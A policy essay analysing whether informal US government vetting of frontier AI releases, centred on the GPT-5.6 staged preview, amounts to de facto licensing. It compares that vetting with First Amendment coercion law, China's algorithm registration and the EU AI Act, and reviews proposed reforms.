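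The staged release of GPT-5.6 is the best evidence that indirect control can amount to licensing. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI objected but complied.

The Center for American Progress is less convincing when it says the administration punishes companies that don't comply with its requests. Anthropic had already cooperated with officials when it received the export directive. The directive shows that officials could stop a model, but not that they stopped this one because Anthropic had avoided a review. The framework for that review did not yet exist.

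The think tank also says that the "green light" reported for GPT-5.6 formalised government approval. This overstates the evidence, because the report of a green light relied on an anonymous source and nobody has published a written approval.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a similar charge from the right. After the August briefing, he told Semafor that the administration seemed likely to produce something more burdensome than Biden's policy through a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". His forecast was based more on the framework's secrecy than on any model that officials had held back.

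The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day the GPT-5.6 preview opened, called the arrangement "involuntary" licensing. It objected that nobody knew how to qualify, and that even the administration did not seem to know what safety practices would satisfy it. If that was true in June, officials were deciding on individual models before they had a standard.

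The charge is harder to dismiss as partisan because political opponents agree on it. But the critics are mostly interpreting the same two episodes, so their agreement adds little evidence about what happened. They also disagree about the remedy. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict models temporarily, with safeguards, while Thierer objects to burdensome federal control of AI in general.

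### The White House's answer

The White House bases its denial mainly on the text of the June order. The official who told Curi that companies need no permission also said that any testing or meetings with government experts were voluntary. This is legally correct. The two White House offices that asked OpenAI to limit its launch have no power to block a model.

But the official's statement doesn't cover what a developer might expect to happen if it refused. The next company that receives such a request could still quote the White House's words when it declined.

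CSIS also called the order "light-touch" and thought the administration had little appetite for regulating AI. That is a fair reading of the order, but CSIS was responding to its release on June 2, ten days before the export directive. Nobody could tell from the order's text how officials would use their other powers.

The developers' praise has the same timing problem. Sam Altman endorsed the order within days of the signing, and Tillipman quotes Anthropic calling it "an important step in strengthening America's leadership in AI". By the end of the month, both companies were objecting to the government's actions. OpenAI did not want its customer-by-customer preview to become the norm. Anthropic warned that if models were withdrawn over a "narrow potential jailbreak" across the industry, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments", quoted in Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's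 New AI Model* (2026).

OpenAI called for licensing in 2023, so its approval of the June order doesn't show that the order isn't a form of licensing. Just Security argues that leading developers with good access to officials may prefer a system based on official discretion, since it lets them help write the rules and keep competitors out.

The release of GPT-5.6 fits the definition of de facto licensing. The evidence for a continuing licensing system is weaker because it relies heavily on one model's 13-day preview and on anonymous reports about later models. It would be a much better test if a developer released a powerful model over officials' objections, but none is known to have tried.

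The arrangement also lacks one protection of a real licence, which is that the authority usually has to follow a procedure before withdrawing it. The Commerce Department could have sent OpenAI an export letter the day after the launch, whatever officials told the company in July. Developers may therefore have to wait as they would for a licence, but without this protection.

### When pressure becomes unlawful coercion

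American officials may criticise a company and try to persuade it to change its behaviour, but the First Amendment limits their use of threats to suppress speech. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) traces the rule to *Bantam Books v. Sullivan*, a 1963 Supreme Court case. A Rhode Island commission had sent distributors lists of books it considered unsuitable for minors and asked for their cooperation. It told them that the police had the lists and that it could recommend prosecutions, and police officers then followed up. The Court held that this was a "system of informal censorship".

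The Court applied the rule again in 2024 in *NRA v. Vullo*. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers in New York, had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices held unanimously that this would be unconstitutional if the allegations were true, which means an offer of leniency can be as coercive as a threat. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that an official "cannot do indirectly what she is barred from doing directly", as quoted in the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*.

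The Court found four questions helpful in deciding whether an official has coerced a company: what wording and tone the official used, whether the official has regulatory authority, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

OpenAI would have had a mixed case on these questions. It publicly described the government's approach as a request, and no published account quotes an official threatening it. The offices that made the request could not punish OpenAI themselves, but the Commerce Department had just acted against a competitor. A judge looking at the whole context might find an implied threat, but OpenAI would first have had to say that it felt threatened.

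Courts disagree about how strong government pressure must be to violate the First Amendment. Lakier (2026) explains in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* that some courts looked for threats that would "overwhelm" a company. OpenAI, a rich company with good lawyers, would struggle to meet that standard. Lakier argues that *Vullo* replaced it with a categorical rule that officials may never use threats or promises, however weak or unsuccessful, to get around the First Amendment. But Lakier accepts that lower courts may miss this change, because the Supreme Court did not expressly reject their earlier decisions.

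Even under Lakier's reading, the official must be trying to suppress protected speech. In the early 1960s, critics accused President Kennedy of threatening steel companies with antitrust investigations and the loss of Pentagon contracts to keep steel prices down. That pressure resembled what AI developers face today, but it would not meet this requirement because it targeted prices rather than speech.

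Courts have not settled whether a model or its output is speech. One of the first judges to consider the question was not persuaded that a language model's words are speech. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) calls that conclusion contrary to law and logic, and warns that it would let the government dictate what models say. A developer would have its best First Amendment case against officials who wanted a model to give different answers about politics, and a harder one against officials who wanted it to stop breaking into computers.

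The Cato Institute thinks the risk of retaliation is especially high for products like AI that people can use to create expressive content. The Center for American Progress says it can easily imagine the administration secretly demanding changes to a model's content before release. Neither cites an example of such a demand, but the existing secrecy would make one hard to discover.

### Limits on contracts and agencies

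The government has more freedom when it buys something, but there are limits on the conditions it can attach. Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, it may not make people give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit, even one it was free to refuse them. In 2013, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups had to adopt a policy opposing prostitution to receive federal money for fighting HIV. The government could decide what the programme paid for, but could not use the money to control the groups' speech outside it.

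By the same reasoning, an agency can almost certainly insist on testing a model it plans to use. A contract that stopped the developer from publicly criticising the administration would very likely be unconstitutional. The law is less clear on a demand to test every model the developer makes, including those the agency will never buy. That demand goes beyond the purchase, but the developer would have to identify the right it was giving up, and refusing a security test is not obviously speech. The two courts in the Anthropic cases disagreed on a related question, whether the Pentagon had punished the company for its speech or for refusing a contract term.

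Administrative law is the other main limit. Agencies need authority from Congress to impose binding rules, and Just Security expects courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit system with no plausible basis in statute. Companies can also challenge agency decisions that are arbitrary or made without the required procedure.

But an informal request, like a designation under the June order, usually isn't subject to this kind of review because it has no formal legal consequences. No one can sue the president under the law on agency decisions either, and whether that law covers a White House office depends largely on how much independent authority the office has.

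### Why informal requests rarely reach a court

Lakier notes that officials can hide informal pressure more easily than formal action, and that companies' incentives will keep many cases out of court. A developer that will soon need the same officials' goodwill could reasonably choose to lose two weeks of sales rather than sue them.

Customers are in a weaker legal position. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), people who accused federal officials of pressuring social media companies to remove posts lost because they had not established standing to sue. A software company that had to wait for GPT-5.6 would face a similar difficulty, because it would have to show that government pressure caused its loss, and the government could reply that OpenAI made its own decision.

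The slowness of courts also helps the government. The preview of GPT-5.6 ended after 13 days, long before a court could have held a trial. American courts sometimes hear a dispute that has ended if it is likely to happen again to the same party and such disputes always end too soon to litigate. OpenAI could perhaps have used that exception, but winning a year later would not have recovered the lost sales.

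### China's registration and safety review

Critics of government vetting often point to China, where a registration system became an approval system. In 2022 China began requiring internet platforms to register certain algorithms with the state. Platforms had ten working days after launch to register, so the requirement did not at first delay releases. In 2023 the government added security assessments for generative AI services that could influence public opinion, a category that includes most public chatbots.

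In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) writes that Chinese regulators began withholding approval until they were satisfied that a model was safe and consistent with "core socialist values". The government can now veto an AI product and control what it may tell people. Loesel works for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, and was arguing against the American vetting plans reported in May 2026.

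The comparison shows how officials can turn a registration into a licence by leaving it unfinished. Loesel fears that American conditions could also expand, from safeguards against hacking to a demand that the company explain why its model disagrees with federal policy. This fear has some basis, because the administration already sets terms on political neutrality for the models that agencies buy.

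But China started with a legal duty to register, and the June 2026 order has no equivalent. American developers can also sue over a formal refusal, and courts have recently ruled against the government. Developers have less of that protection against informal pressure, but a president who wanted to stop every unapproved chatbot would still need a law.

In one respect, Chinese developers know more about their review than American developers do about theirs. A Chinese standards committee published technical requirements in 2024, including how many test questions a company should use. Publishing them made the review more predictable but did nothing to protect users from censorship.

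### The EU AI Act

The EU has nearly the opposite combination. It has strong formal powers but does not require approval before each release. Developers of powerful general-purpose models must notify the Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. If it finds a serious problem, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

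The AI Act calls the Commission's demand for such a measure a "request", the same word OpenAI used for what it received from the US government. In the EU, a company can be fined under a published law for ignoring the request, and it can challenge the Commission in court. The American request had no stated penalty, so OpenAI had to guess what would happen if it refused.

Of the features covered by the six tests, the EU system has a standard, a power to stop release, stated reasons and an appeal. It isn't licensing because it imposes no duty to apply for approval, even though the Commission has a clearer power to remove a model than any American office has under the June order.

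Under this design, the Commission may act too late. The Act mostly doesn't cover research and testing before a model reaches the market, and an evaluation after release can't undo an attack that happened in the first week. This matters most for open-weight models, because an order to withdraw one doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. The American review, by contrast, is meant to find dangers before release.

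### How voluntary rules harden

Voluntary rules in the United States have sometimes become binding without anyone planning a licence. One of the two cases compared in Liu (2026), *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, is the voluntary Cybersecurity Framework that NIST published in 2014. Two years later, officials reorganised the annual security audits of federal agencies around it. In 2017 a presidential order made agencies use the framework, and a budget-office memo gave them 90 days to report on their progress. An agency that did badly risked losing funding for its computer systems. The framework then spread through government contracts, and several states gave companies that followed it a legal defence after a data breach.

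President Barack Obama's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a voluntary code from 2012, had no such success. In 2015 the administration drafted a bill to make the code enforceable, but industry thought the draft too strict, consumer groups thought it too weak, and no member of Congress sponsored it.

Liu attributes the difference to who had to comply. The executive branch controlled the agencies that used the cybersecurity framework, but it could not use budgets or contracts to pressure most companies that collect personal data. If this is right, the June 2026 review is most likely to become compulsory for developers that sell to the government. A start-up with only private customers might never have to take part.

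Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that the September accord also now has deadlines. On December 3, the leaders of Trump's AI task force and the companies agreed on dates for its four main goals, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month. The accord is still not binding, but a company without an auditor in January will have visibly missed a deadline, which is harder to explain than slow progress towards a general promise.

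### Proposed reforms

Many of the proposed reforms would give the American arrangement something it lacks, such as a standard, reasons for decisions or a way to appeal them. These reforms would make it fairer but also more like formal licensing, so they are attractive mainly to people who accept that some government review is necessary.

Under Tillipman's division between public standards and secret threat details, test prompts, attack methods and scoring rules would still be secret. But a company could aim to score just below a public threshold. Spreading the tests among several accredited assessors would limit the damage from any one theft but give thieves more targets.

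The Federation of American Scientists proposes smaller changes that would keep the June order's structure. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, would assess models before officials made the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. After consulting the NSA and CISA, NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

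The federation admits that another assessor would take time and resources, and officials have only 30 days of access. The centres are also more independent of the developers than of the government. The Defense Department would choose them, and many already work for the agencies whose judgements they would check. They could catch technical errors but might be reluctant to contradict an important client.

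The Center for American Progress wants its proposed disclosure and court review to apply whichever legal power an administration uses, which would prevent officials from avoiding scrutiny by switching from the June order to export controls. It also suggests that Congress might be able to override a restriction. But an immediate public explanation could show attackers how to misuse the model, so the government might need to delay some details. Court review would also have to be very fast to help a company whose product was offline for 18 days.

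Congress would struggle to override a president who wanted to keep a restriction. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by a vote that bypasses the president, so an override would normally require two-thirds of both houses.

The Atlantic Council wants the Commerce Department to publish criteria for restricting a model that is already in use, and Congress to write them into law. This would directly address the weakness of the Fable order. But a new danger might not fit the criteria, so the law would probably need an emergency exception, which a future administration could abuse.

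Loesel would keep the government's role small. Developers would continue to share new models with CAISI voluntarily, and the government would use the time before release to prepare for any threats it found. This would need no new law, and officials would have no licence to withhold. But if CAISI found something alarming, the public would have to rely on the developer's good judgement.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's October proposal mainly concerns work inside the companies. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reports that developers would have to tell the government how they use AI to build new models. A review shortly before release can miss this. Disclosure would help officials decide whether they needed to stop that work, but it would not let them stop it.

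The companies would have good reason to worry about trade secrets, since their research methods are among their most valuable property. The Institute for Law & AI also warns that laws requiring companies to publish information about their AI systems can face First Amendment challenges. A confidential report to an agency would probably be easier to defend than compulsory publication, but outsiders would have to trust officials to act on it.
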